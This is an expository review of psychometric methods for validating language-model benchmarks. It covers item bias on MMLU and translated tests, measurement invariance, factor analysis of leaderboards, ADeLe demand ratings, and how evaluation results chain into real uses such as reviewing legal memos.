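MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, has 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) fitted item response curves to the answers of 1,000 open-weight models from a public leaderboard.

The check on test-takers compared three families of models with 319 Llama models, within ten bands of ability. The Mantel-Haenszel method flagged 42.9% of the questions as B or C for the Mixtral family, 44.9% for Solar and 30.2% for Yi. In each comparison, this share was about 7 percentage points higher for science and maths questions than for the rest.

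Even when models from two families have the same overall ability, they often differ on particular questions. The number of such questions doesn't show how far the overall comparison is off, because the differences can cancel out. If 20 of our 400 word problems each favour family A by 10 percentage points and another 20 favour family B by as much, the effects cancel. If 120 problems all favour family A by 10 points, its overall score is 3 points too high. An evaluator should therefore report the direction of the effects and their sum as well as the number of questions flagged.

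Difficulty also varies between generations of models. When Paquin and Jain estimated it separately from 99 early models and 606 more recent ones, the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.83. Estimation error alone would have lowered the correlation only to about 0.97.

The main part of the audit compares groups of questions instead of groups of models. Paquin and Jain measured nine features of each question's text, such as how often it names people or places and how many steps of reasoning the question seems to need. They then tested whether these features were related to difficulty in the same way for science and maths questions as for the others. This loosely resembles a check for measurement invariance, but, as they acknowledge, it can't show that the test is unfair to any model.

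They conclude that MMLU's overall score mainly measures the recall of facts and not reasoning. Their evidence is weaker than this suggests:

- Only one of the nine features clearly differed between the two groups of questions. A higher density of names went with greater difficulty in science and maths questions but not elsewhere.
- The feature meant to capture the depth of reasoning had almost the same relationship with difficulty in both groups.
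- A joint test of all nine features, under the strictest method, gave a p-value of 0.060, just short of the usual threshold.
- Models' abilities on the two groups of questions correlated at 0.965.

Paquin and Jain also warn that picking the 50 best models by overall score will miss 22% of the 50 best at science and maths. But when they replaced the 19 science and maths subjects with randomly chosen ones, the figure was 22.4%. Ranking models on any 19 subjects might therefore give a somewhat different order from the whole exam, whether or not those subjects require more reasoning.

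### Translated questions

Developers of multilingual benchmarks often translate English questions and assume that the questions' relative difficulty stays about the same. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested this assumption with about 100 small models (under 20 billion parameters). The models answered 250 grade-school maths problems in 11 languages and 400 MMLU questions in seven.

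Dhar and colleagues fitted the curves separately in each language and compared how the items ranked. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if the items rank identically in every language. With 11 languages, unrelated rankings would give an average W of about 0.09.

| What they ranked the maths problems by | Agreement across 11 languages |
|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0.54 |
| Guessing | 0.41 |
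| Discrimination | 0.19 |

Difficulty therefore partly carries over between languages, but the problems that best separate strong models from weak ones in English mostly differ from those that do so in another language. Difficulty rankings were much more similar between German and Russian (correlation 0.72) than between French and Telugu (0.19). On MMLU, the difficulty ranking of science and medicine questions changed less across languages than that of other questions.

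To look for DIF, Dhar and colleagues had to allow for models doing worse overall in some languages. They used the quarter of items whose ranks varied least as anchors to put each language on the English scale, then tested whether each remaining item was harder or easier than expected from the anchors. On average, 48.3% of the maths problems and 31.8% of the MMLU questions shifted significantly. The rates were highest in Swahili for MMLU (69%) and in Swahili and Telugu for maths (63% each). For a model whose ability matched the item's difficulty, a significant shift typically changed the chance of a right answer by about 38 percentage points.

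A poor translation could cause such a shift, and so could a word that a small model has rarely seen in Swahili. Dhar and colleagues recommend checking items individually and retranslating or removing those that shift. The anchors can't reveal a handicap that affects all the items. If weak Swahili made every problem one unit harder, the method would count that as lower ability. That is right for a claim about helping Swahili-speaking pupils, but would be misleading for a claim about mathematical reasoning apart from language.

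When a test's language changes, the ranking of models may change less than their scores do. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) gave twenty models a test of cultural values, and eleven of them also took it in Russian. The ranking remained stable across languages, topics, roles and settings, even where scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. The test has no right answers, though, so this result is only weak evidence that rankings on a maths benchmark would be similarly stable.

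### Personality tests given to models

Most formal tests of invariance between humans and models concern personality, so they provide little evidence about capabilities. But they show how a test that works for people can fail for models.

The usual personality questionnaires measure the Big Five traits by asking people whether they agree or disagree with statements. Someone who agrees with "I am extraverted" should disagree with "I am introverted". *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* reports that models often agree with both.

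Dorner and colleagues gave one such questionnaire to three models in 2023. According to *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), the models' tendency to agree shifted scores by up to 1.5 points on the answer scale, and the items did not group into five traits as they do in people. The test therefore failed at the configural level, the least demanding one. A common reliability measure, which checks whether a test's items are consistent with each other, still looked acceptable in some cases.

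Other studies reached similar conclusions. *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) compared the structure of two personality questionnaires in people and in three models, and suggests that the traits these questionnaires measure may not exist in models. In *Personality Without Persons?*, four of the five personality traits measured were nearly indistinguishable in the models' answers, and differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores.

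Models sometimes reproduce the factor structure of human answers when they imitate particular people. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) tested models that used information about real people to answer a Big Five questionnaire on their behalf. With only demographic information, Gemma-4-31B-it and gpt-oss-120b achieved configural invariance with the human answers. DeepSeek V4-Flash did so only after one item was removed, and Qwen 3.5 Plus needed more items removed. Configural invariance alone does not justify comparing the models' average scores with people's.

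### Tests of ability given to humans and models

A tendency to agree matters less in maths problems, because they have right answers, but comparing people with models still assumes that the items work alike for both. Suppose our model and a class of twelve-year-olds both score 86% on the 400 word problems. The children mostly fail problems with long calculations, while the model mostly fails those with irrelevant numbers. If we add 100 problems with long calculations, and the model solves 98 and the children 70, the model leads 88% to 83%. Adding problems with irrelevant numbers instead would put the children ahead. Whether the model is "at human level" therefore depends on the mix of problems.

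Evidence from real exams suggests that there is serious reason to doubt that test questions work alike for people and models. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) tested 18 models on multiple-choice questions from three school subjects, partly to see whether the questions that people find hard are also hard for models. No model resembled people closely enough to replace them in trials of new questions. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews several such studies. Models often preserve much of the human order of difficulty, but how much varies widely between subjects and tests. If the order differs a lot, too few questions may work alike to serve as anchors, and "equal ability" between a person and a model has no clear meaning.

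Tests from cognitive psychology allow a more detailed comparison because they include conditions designed to provoke particular errors. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) adapted 13 such tasks as text, gave them to 54 open-weight models and compared each result with human data from the study the task came from. In one task, the n-back, the test-taker sees a series of items and must say whether the current item matches the one a fixed number of places earlier. A lure is an item that matches one the wrong number of places earlier.

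Like people, the models responded wrongly to lures more often than to ordinary non-matching items. But they also responded wrongly to ordinary non-matching items far more often than people did, which suggests that something other than confusion about distance lowered their scores. The shared pattern is therefore not enough to show that the test measures the same kind of memory in models and people. In tasks that asked for a bet on each answer, most models always bet the same amount, including some that answered accurately.

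These results show only that the models' scores can't be interpreted the way human scores are, not that the models lack memory or reasoning. The human interpretation has to be tested before anyone relies on it, as does the theory of human abilities that Freiesleben proposes to borrow.

### How strict to be

Hardly any test meets Meredith's condition exactly. Sočan calls the full definition "overly restrictive" and hard to check in practice, and reports that most researchers consider scalar invariance sufficient. Under scalar invariance, two test-takers with the same ability have the same expected score, so average scores are comparable. Many researchers also accept partial invariance, in which a few items work differently between groups and the comparison relies on the rest. In our example, we could compare families A and B on distances, ages and mixtures, and we would find no gap.

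Meredith wanted strict invariance when people compare individuals, because unequal residual variances affect who passes a cut-off. Suppose every model in both families has an expected score of 80%, but scores typically vary around it by 5 points in family A and by 10 in family B. A buyer who shortlists every model that scores above 90% would select about 2% of family A and 16% of family B, although all the models are equally able.

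Sočan shows that even under strict invariance, individuals with equal scores can differ in expected ability if their groups differ in average ability. If one model family is less able on average, a high score from one of its models is more likely to be partly luck. When the families' average abilities differ by one standard deviation and the score's reliability is 0.80 in both, two models with equal scores differ in expected ability by 0.2 standard deviations. With a reliability of 0.98, they differ by only 0.02. The difference may be negligible on a long benchmark, but it can matter on a short one.

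Economists have given a reason to be strict about whole-test scores too. *Measuring Knowledge* used data from an early childhood programme that tested narrowly defined skills with equivalent sets of tasks. It found that children who were comparable on these detailed measures did not have the same scores on the usual broad measures of skill. A study that used the broad scores to measure gaps between groups, or the effect of a programme, could therefore reach a wrong conclusion.

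An invariance violation should be judged by its size relative to the difference that the claim rests on. If DIF could shift the gap between two families by at most 1 point, it could explain all of a half-point lead but only a small part of a 15-point lead. Requiring perfect invariance would therefore mean rejecting the 15-point lead despite good evidence for it, and ignoring DIF would mean accepting a half-point lead that DIF alone could have produced.

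### Few models, many relatives

These methods were designed for hundreds or thousands of people who took a test independently. Models are fewer, and many are copies or modified versions of each other. Only 869 of the 1,000 models in the MMLU audit are distinct, and they come from 50 combinations of family and size. If one base model was trained on a question, dozens of its descendants may answer it correctly for that reason. The Mantel-Haenszel check would count each of them as separate evidence, so some of the flags in the audit may reflect the history of a few base models more than a property of a whole family.

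Smaller samples can also raise the rate of false alarms. Didenko and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that standard methods that allow for related data need about 50 independent groups. With only 11 to 20 models, a statistical test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time may do so 8% to 12% of the time. Sometimes the analysis fails altogether. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which compares models' survey answers with people's, dropped its formal check of invariance because the statistical models could not be fitted reliably.

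Leaderboards also contain whatever models people chose to submit, not a random sample. Both studies of item difficulty described here used only open-weight models, so the flags they put on items may not apply to the latest closed models. Few developers have released enough of those to form a group.

Evaluators have an advantage over psychologists, because they can change whatever they suspect is unfair and give a model the test again. If family B trails family A by 5 points, and the gap disappears when the scoring program accepts "240 dollars", the scoring rule caused the gap. Two models are enough for this check.

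## Checking whether several benchmarks measure one capability

A claim that a model can reason mathematically is also a prediction about other tests. If the 400 word problems measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on them should also do well at writing proofs and finding flaws in arguments (convergent evidence). Scores on the word problems should correlate less strongly with scores on, say, a history quiz (discriminant evidence).

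In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns explains why a broad claim needs evidence that scores on related benchmarks agree, and that they agree less closely with scores on unrelated ones. Suppose models' scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, agree with their scores on FrontierMath, a much harder set, but agree just as closely with their scores on geography trivia. That would be evidence of some general success on benchmarks, but not of a separate mathematical ability.

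### Traits and methods

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske pointed out that two tests can also agree because they use the same method. They proposed measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and putting all the correlations in one table called the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

Suppose an evaluator tests 100 models on maths and history, with a multiple-choice test and a written test of each.

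| | Maths, multiple choice | Maths, written | History, multiple choice | History, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, multiple choice | (0.90) | | | |
| Maths, written | 0.54 | (0.90) | | |
| History, multiple choice | 0.67 | 0.27 | (0.90) | |
| History, written | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.54 | (0.90) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, and the rest are correlations between different tests. The two maths tests correlate at 0.54, which is convergent evidence. But the multiple-choice maths test correlates more strongly with the multiple-choice history test, at 0.67. Campbell and Fiske would expect a maths test to correlate most strongly with other maths tests, so the multiple-choice maths test fails their criterion.

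One explanation for the 0.67 correlation between the multiple-choice tests is that some models are better at ruling out implausible options, which helps them in both subjects. The two written tests have no options to rule out, and they correlate at only 0.41. An evaluator who had run only the multiple-choice tests might have attributed their correlation to general ability.

The methods have to differ in ways that could affect scores. Going from four answer options to five barely changes the method. An evaluator of language models could compare multiple choice with written answers, or single questions with long tasks that involve tools. Contamination can also produce agreement between tests. If the questions in two benchmarks came from the same websites, a model trained on those sites may do well on both.

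### What factor analysis does

A leaderboard with 19 benchmarks has 171 correlations, too many to interpret one by one. Factor analysis looks for a few latent factors, unobserved variables that would explain why the scores rise and fall together. It treats a model's standardised score on benchmark *i* as

xᵢ = λᵢ₁f₁ + λᵢ₂f₂ + … + eᵢ

- f₁ and f₂ are the model's levels on the factors.
- λᵢ₁ and λᵢ₂ are the loadings, which say how strongly the benchmark depends on each factor.
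- eᵢ is everything peculiar to that benchmark, including chance.

If three benchmarks share a single factor, with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, each pair should correlate at the product of its loadings, which gives 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. Factor analysis estimates the loadings from the correlations.

A single factor can't explain the correlations in the table of maths and history tests. If it did, the product of the two correlations between tests of the same subject would equal the product of the two correlations between tests that share neither subject nor format, because both would equal the product of all four loadings. But the first product is 0.54 × 0.54 = 0.29 and the second is 0.27 × 0.27 = 0.07.

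Researchers have to decide how many factors to keep. Under a common rule, parallel analysis, they keep a factor only if it explains more variation than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size. They also have to name the factors, usually by looking at which benchmarks load on each one.

Studies of language models have found very different numbers of factors. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found three factors across 29 models, and in 2026, Maimon and colleagues found eight across 60. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) attributes such differences as much to the rules for keeping factors as to the data.

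### Rival readings of a dominant factor

Factor analyses of benchmark scores often find one factor that explains most of the agreement between benchmarks. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac found such a factor across 591 models and called it "Artificial General Ability". There are at least four ways to interpret a factor like this.

| Reading | Why scores would rise together | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | The same ability helps with every task | See whether the factor predicts success on very different tasks |
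| Model size | Larger models do better at most things | Compare models of the same size |
| Release date | Newer models have better training data and methods | Compare models released at about the same time |
| Skill at tests | Some models are better at using answer options or have seen similar questions | Use new items and other test methods |

A factor shared by several benchmarks can reflect both model size and capability, since a larger model may score higher because it is more able. In the same way, older children usually have larger vocabularies and are better at arithmetic. But a factor that mostly reflects age would be little help in deciding which of two ten-year-olds is better at arithmetic, and a factor that mostly reflects size may not help much in comparing two models of the same size.

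The choice of models can create a dominant factor by itself. Suppose ten large models average 80% in both maths and history, and ten small ones average 40% in both. Within each group, scores in each subject have a standard deviation of about 5 points, and maths and history scores are uncorrelated. Over all 20 models, the scores still correlate at about 0.94, because the large models beat the small ones at both subjects.

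The ADeLe Team, who favour a different method, point out that factor analysis also can't find a capability that nearly all the models have or nearly all lack. If every model in the sample reads English perfectly, reading will not appear as a factor, even though every test depends on it.

### Separating size from capability

Kearns argues that factor models and scaling laws each leave out something important. Factor models allow for measurement error in each benchmark but don't account for model size, so the main factor they find may largely reflect size. Scaling laws, which predict performance from a model's size, training data or computation, take size into account but usually leave out measurement error.

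In 2024, Ruan and colleagues proposed a kind of scaling law that first uses principal component analysis to reduce benchmark scores to a few capability scores. Principal component analysis has no error term, so if one benchmark's scoring rule marks the answer "240 dollars" wrong, the effect of that rule can end up in the capability scores and distort predictions for benchmarks without it.

Kearns's structured capabilities model combines the two approaches. Size influences capabilities, and capabilities influence scores:

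capability = w × log(size) + other differences between models

transformed score = loading × capability + benchmark error

The transformed score is log[(s − c)/(1 − s)], where *s* is the share of right answers and *c* is the share expected from guessing. It accounts for scores levelling off near the guessing rate and near 100%. On a test with four options per question, going from 85% to 95% counts for more than twice as much as going from 62.5% to 72.5%.

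Kearns fitted the model to the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, which range from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. The open models had from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. Scores on pairs of tasks had an average correlation of 0.64. After Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted, the average was still 0.48, so size explains only some of the correlation.

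An ordinary factor model, without the size term or the transformation, found one factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks share. Size explained 47% of the differences between models on this factor. The structured model instead found three main factors, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation:

- One had its highest loadings on tasks such as counting objects and working out dates.
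- Another depended more on sarcasm, humour and judgements about causes.
- The smallest appeared mostly in the largest models and concerned tasks with many steps, such as tracking objects as people swap them.

Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a proxy for size, but the results only partly support this. When Kearns transformed the scores but left out size, the analysis produced nearly the same three factors, which accounted for 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variation. The transformation therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, with the size term contributing little. Size also still explains between 38% and 55% of the differences between AI models on each of the three factors in the structured model. Adding size improved two standard measures that weigh fit against complexity, but made other measures of fit slightly worse.

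Kearns also tested whether the capability estimates predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. For each task, Kearns fitted a formula to the lowest-scoring 80% of models and used it to predict the scores of the top 20%.

| Basis for the prediction | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.16 |
| Ruan and colleagues' method | 1.47 |
| Size alone | 3.56 |

The structured model beat Ruan and colleagues' method on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference between their average errors could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). About 70% of the average advantage came from a single task about sequences of events. Both methods did much better than model size alone, so the scores contain useful information that size doesn't capture.

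Every task in Kearns's analysis was multiple choice. Campbell and Fiske's standard is to measure several traits by several methods, but Kearns used only one method, so some of the agreement between scores may come from skill at answering multiple-choice questions.

### Do economic benchmarks measure something separate?

Some newer benchmarks imitate paid work. If they measure a capability that other benchmarks miss, a company should look at their scores separately before buying a model. Otherwise, an overall score may be enough.

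Zhu examined this on a public leaderboard from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, as it stood on 6 July 2026. The main analysis used 96 configurations (models with a particular reasoning setting) with scores on all 12 benchmarks. Four of these benchmarks were "economic": GDPval (which imitates professional work), Terminal-Bench, and two tests of AI agents that use tools in conversations. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and pass marks before the analysis.

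Developers now seldom publish the size of their leading models, so Zhu used release date instead. When Zhu extracted three factors, the main one accounted for 74.5% of the shared variation, and release date explained about half of the differences between models on that factor. After Zhu removed the date trend from every score, the main factor's share fell to 59.6%. The 14.9-point fall just missed the 15-point pass mark, and its 95% interval runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so there may have been no real fall. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the fall was 24.1 points.

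Zhu regards the date trend as real, because newer models are better at many things. Removing the trend helps show what the benchmarks measure beyond general progress. A buyer can do something similar by comparing models released at about the same time.

Zhu then applied two tests. In the structural test, Zhu checked whether the economic benchmarks form their own factor after the date adjustment. They did not, because parallel analysis kept only one factor. The economic benchmarks did group together when Zhu extracted three factors, but none of the usual rules for choosing the number of factors supported keeping three.

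For the predictive test, Zhu left out one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11 benchmarks. The average of those 11 explained 77% of the differences between models on the left-out benchmark, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small but statistically clear, both overall and on three of the four economic benchmarks.

The two results are compatible because the tests set different standards. Parallel analysis keeps a second factor only if it stands out from what random data would produce. With 96 configurations, the second factor needed an eigenvalue of 1.57, and it reached 0.91. A much weaker pattern can still improve predictions. For example, if some models are slightly better at long tasks than their average suggests and slightly worse at recalling facts, the difference may be too small to count as a factor, but taking it into account will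 still improve predictions for a new long task.

The predictive test doesn't show that there is a separate economic capability, though, because using three factors also improved the predictions for seven of the eight other benchmarks. The leaderboard therefore seems to reflect more than one dimension, but the additional ones need not be economic. Zhu also left the other three economic benchmarks among the predictors. Leaving out all four at once would have tested more strictly whether they contain anything that the academic benchmarks miss.

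The result also depends on the prediction method. Three factors predicted better than the single average with both linear methods Zhu tried, but worse with both decision-tree methods. The linear methods were more accurate overall, which is a reason to give them more weight. There is modest support for the claim that one overall score misses some useful information, but very little for the claim that economic benchmarks measure a separate capability.

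### Rating what each item demands

The results of factor analysis can change when the set of models changes. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents ADeLe, a method that analyzes the items instead. It defines a set of demands in advance and rates how much of each an item requires.

Eleven of the 18 demands are cognitive, such as attention, logical reasoning and quantitative reasoning, and five are fields of knowledge. The other two, atypicality and volume, can make an item harder without requiring more reasoning or knowledge. Atypicality is how unlikely the item is to have appeared in books or online, and volume reflects how long the item would take a competent person. A separate rating records how hard it is to guess the answer.

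Each demand has levels from 0 to "5 or above", with written descriptions and examples. The shopkeeper problem might get a 2 for quantitative reasoning and a 0 for knowledge of natural science. GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. On a sample of items, its agreement with the consensus of five people averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

To measure a model's ability on one demand, Zhou and colleagues keep only the items on which no other demand has a higher level. They fit a curve to the share of correct answers at each level and, as in item response theory, define the model's ability as the level where the curve crosses 50%. For example, Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. They repeat this for all 18 demands to get the model's ability profile.

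An ability estimated from a model's success rate at each difficulty level should not depend on how many easy and hard items the benchmark has. Llama got 62% of the natural science items right. If an evaluator added 500 copies of every level 5 item, Llama's accuracy would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level, and therefore its ability, would stay the same. Unlike the results of factor analysis, the estimate also doesn't depend on which other models took the test. It still depends on the difficulty ratings, and on new items at a given level being as hard for the model as the old ones.

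Zhou and colleagues profiled the abilities of 15 models. Abilities in the knowledge fields depended mostly on model size, while logical and quantitative reasoning were higher in models that reason at length before answering. This is useful discriminant evidence, because abilities that respond to different changes are unlikely to be the same.

### How well ADeLe predicts success

Comparing an item's demands with a model's abilities can explain a failure. If a model has an ability of 4 in quantitative reasoning but 2 in natural science, and an item demands 1 in the first and 4 in the second, the model will probably fail for lack of scientific knowledge. To predict results more accurately, Zhou and colleagues train a separate statistical predictor for each model, using the item ratings and the model's past results.

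The ADeLe Team use AUROC to report how well these predictors separate successes from failures. AUROC is the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen item the model got right than to a randomly chosen item it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.50, and perfect separation would score 1.

| Model | New items from tasks used in training | Items from tasks left out of training |
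|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Average of all 15 models | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The averages differ by less than 0.03, so the ratings are nearly as useful on unfamiliar tasks as on familiar ones. But given one success and one failure, a predictor with an AUROC of 0.80 still ranks them in the wrong order one time in five. That may be accurate enough for deciding which of several models should handle a question, but it would be a poor basis for letting a model pay invoices without a check.

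Accurate prediction also doesn't establish that models have these 18 capabilities. Zhou and colleagues say that atypicality, volume and ease of guessing account for an important part of the predictability, and none of these is a kind of reasoning or knowledge. The ADeLe Team found that the initial choice of dimensions is "not that relevant" if researchers then build predictive models and select the most useful dimensions. If quite different lists of capabilities predict about equally well, researchers can't tell from the predictions which list is right.

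GPT-4o produced all the ratings, so two demands may seem related because GPT-4o tends to rate them alike, which is another example of a shared method. Some demands have very few difficult items. Verbal expression, for example, has only one usable item at the top level. The 15 models come from three families, none is newer than early 2025, and every task is text-only. Stronger models may succeed at nearly all the existing levels, which would put their 50% point beyond the items tested. The ADeLe Team acknowledge that newer models and agents require new versions.

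### What ADeLe finds in existing benchmarks

Demand ratings can also help check whether a benchmark measures what its designers said it would. Zhou and colleagues look for two problems. A benchmark lacks specificity if its items also make demands its designers did not intend to measure. It lacks sensitivity if it has too few items at some levels of the intended demand.

The ADeLe Team checked 14 benchmarks and gave each a validity percentage, which appears to be the number of dimensions the benchmark both claims and measures divided by the number it either claims or measures. SciBench, a set of science problems, had the highest percentage, at 40%. MMLU-Pro got 17%, and nine benchmarks got 0%, including those made from the SAT and the LSAT, the American admission tests for college and law school.

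These scores are lower than most people would expect, partly because the standard is strict. A benchmark can require a lot of logical reasoning and still fail if nearly all its items require about the same amount, because it then can't show how much reasoning a model can handle. So a score of 0% doesn't mean the LSAT questions involve no reasoning.

After *Nature* published the study in April 2026, Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) said that current benchmarks "do not measure what they claim to measure". The evidence doesn't support so broad a claim, because five of the 14 benchmarks studied measured at least some of their intended dimensions, and the 14 are only a small selection of existing benchmarks. The evidence better supports the school's other conclusion, that studies may disagree about whether AI can reason because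 they test different levels of reasoning. For example, a model can pass a test at level 2 and fail one at level 4, so saying that it "can reason" doesn't describe either result well.

### Tests that agree but do not predict behaviour

Tests can show the expected correlations and still predict a model's behavior poorly. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality that psychologists had developed for people. Respondents rate how much they agree with statements such as "Women seek to gain power by getting control over men."

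Some results looked like good convergent evidence, because three correlations had the direction that theory predicts. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47), as in people. Models that put more weight on authority tended to score higher on benevolent sexism, the view that women are pure and need men's protection (0.43). Models that put more weight on fairness tended to score lower on hostile sexism (−0.37). But with only 17 models, these correlations are very uncertain. The 95% interval for the 0.47, for example, runs from about 0 to 0.8.

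Jung and colleagues then gave the models tasks in which the same attitudes might affect their behaviour.

| Questionnaire | Matched task | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Sexism | Write reference letters for men and women | Differences in the use of gender-stereotyped words |
| Racism | Recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users | Whether white users got better-off neighbourhoods |
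| Morality | Give advice on dilemmas | Which moral values the advice supported |

The questionnaire scores had only weak positive or negative correlations with behaviour in these tasks. For sexism and racism the correlations were negative, so models that looked less prejudiced on the questionnaire tended to show more bias in their behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score, but its letters for women often used stereotyped words such as "warm" and "generous". Within model families, larger models tended to have lower racism scores but show more bias in their housing recommendations.

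All three questionnaires ask whether a model agrees with blunt statements, so their results may match partly because they share a method. Jung and colleagues suggest that a statement such as "Women are too easily offended" may trigger safety training that a request for a reference letter does not. Some models also answered inconsistently. When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to only 19% of the sexism items.

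The matched tasks are imperfect measures too. Each questionnaire had only one, and counting stereotyped words is a rough way to detect sexism, so better tasks might have agreed more closely with the questionnaire scores. The problem may also be smaller for tests of ability, because a model has to do some maths to solve a maths problem but only has to state an opinion to answer a questionnaire. Jung and colleagues recommend replacing such questionnaires with tests that resemble real tasks.

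## Carrying a result over to a use, and narrowing the claim when a test fails

Reynolds argues that two well-supported inferences do not automatically join into a supported chain, and proposes a way to check whether they do. For example, a publisher may have two good studies, one in which a model solves 86% of school word problems and another in which teachers who check a model's answers catch 90% of the wrong ones. Multiplying 14% by 10% would suggest that only 1.4% of the answers that reach pupils will be wrong, but the studies may concern different models, problems and mistakes.

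### Comparing two studies field by field

The check begins by describing each study in five fields. The table does this for the publisher's two studies.

| Field | Word-problem study | Teacher study |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The model alone | A homework app built on an earlier model |
| Population | 400 problems from one team of writers | Questions that pupils typed |
| Conditions | One instruction, no calculator | The app's own instruction, with a calculator |
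| Outcome | The final number matches the answer key | The teacher notices a wrong final number |
| Period | June 2026 | Autumn 2025 |

Both studies are about "maths problems", but none of the five fields match. For each mismatch, the publisher needs either evidence that the difference doesn't matter or a new study that removes it. The population field should give a rule for which cases count, because a label such as "maths problems" can cover very different collections.

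In Reynolds's example, a model correctly answers 90% of legal questions when the examiner supplies the relevant texts. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from an application that searches a legal database. Both results can be correct while memos reviewed by a lawyer are still unreliable, because the benchmark didn't test searching and the lawyers were looking for invented citations, not missing ones. Suppose that on 20% of requests the application overlooks a controlling case, meaning a precedent that a court would have to follow. Unless the lawyers run their own search, one memo in five will be defective.

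### When the fields match and the prediction still fails

Two studies can also match in every field and still give a wrong prediction when combined. Suppose one study finds that systems with higher benchmark scores produce fewer defective drafts, and another, using the same systems and requests, finds that lawyers catch 90% of the defects. Together they suggest that the higher-scoring systems will leave fewer defects after review. That prediction can fail if the higher-scoring systems mostly overlook authorities, an error lawyers rarely notice, while the lower-scoring ones mostly invent citations, which lawyers nearly always notice.

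| | Lower-scoring system | Higher-scoring system | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Defective drafts | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Defects that lawyers catch | 174 | 6 | 180 |
| Defects left if lawyers caught 90% from each system | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Defects actually left | 6 | 14 | 20 |

The 90% figure is correct for the two systems combined but wrong for each one individually. After review, the system with the better benchmark score has more than twice as many defects as the other.

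If review never introduces a defect, the correct calculation is

P(final defect | score) = P(draft defect | score) × P(lawyers miss it | draft defect, score)

The first study supplies the first factor. The second supplies only P(lawyers miss it | draft defect), which averages over systems with different scores. Using it is safe if, among defective drafts, the lawyers' chance of missing the defect is unrelated to the system's benchmark score, but in the example the two are strongly related.

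Someone could object that "draft defect" was too vague an outcome, and that recording omissions and inventions separately would have revealed a mismatch. Reynolds agrees that this would fix the problem. But an evaluator can't learn to split the outcome just by comparing descriptions, because that requires some knowledge of which mistakes lawyers tend to miss.

In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), some public defenders said that misleading summaries were harder to detect than obvious citation errors. One had asked an AI tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence, and got a plausible answer citing a case that did not support it. Interviews like these don't show how often lawyers miss such errors.

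### An audit of a legal assistant

Reynolds works through a hypothetical audit of a complete workflow. An Ontario employment-law group wants an application to draft one-page research memos, which lawyers will check line by line. The application would handle two kinds of request: whether a termination clause is enforceable, and how much notice an employee is likely to be owed.

The group develops its instructions and scoring rules on old files, then freezes the application. It tests the frozen application on 200 requests of each kind from later files, with only one request per client. Before anyone sees the application's draft of a memo, two lawyers independently list the authorities the memo must cite, so that they don't treat whatever the application found as the right answer.

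The application drafts each memo twice, once normally and once with similar but legally irrelevant cases placed near the top of its search results. Different lawyers review the two versions. People outside the review score each memo before and after it. A memo is defective if it cites a source that can't be found, cites a passage that doesn't support the statement attached to it, or omits an authority on the list.

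The group fixes its decision rule in advance, with a tolerance of 3%. It uses one-sided 95% bounds on the true defect rate, which allow for chance in a sample of 200:

- The test supports the claim if the upper bound is below 3% and no final memo has a citation that leads nowhere.
- The test defeats the claim if the lower bound is above 3% or such a citation remains.
- Any other result leaves the claim unresolved.

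The upper bound is the defect rate at which a result this good or better would occur 5% of the time. For one defect in 200, it is 2.35%, because 0.9765²⁰⁰ + 200 × 0.0235 × 0.9765¹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05.

| Request | Search results | Defective drafts | Defective final memos | Bound on the defect rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause | Normal | 38 | 1 | Upper 2.35% | Supported |
| Termination clause | Irrelevant cases added | 46 | 2 | Upper 3.11% | Unresolved |
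| Notice period | Normal | 52 | 18 | Lower 5.90% | Defeated |
| Notice period | Irrelevant cases added | 61 | 24 | Lower 8.41% | Defeated |

The memos on notice periods also contained two untraceable citations when the search results were normal, and three when irrelevant cases were added to the results. Either number alone would have refuted the claim.

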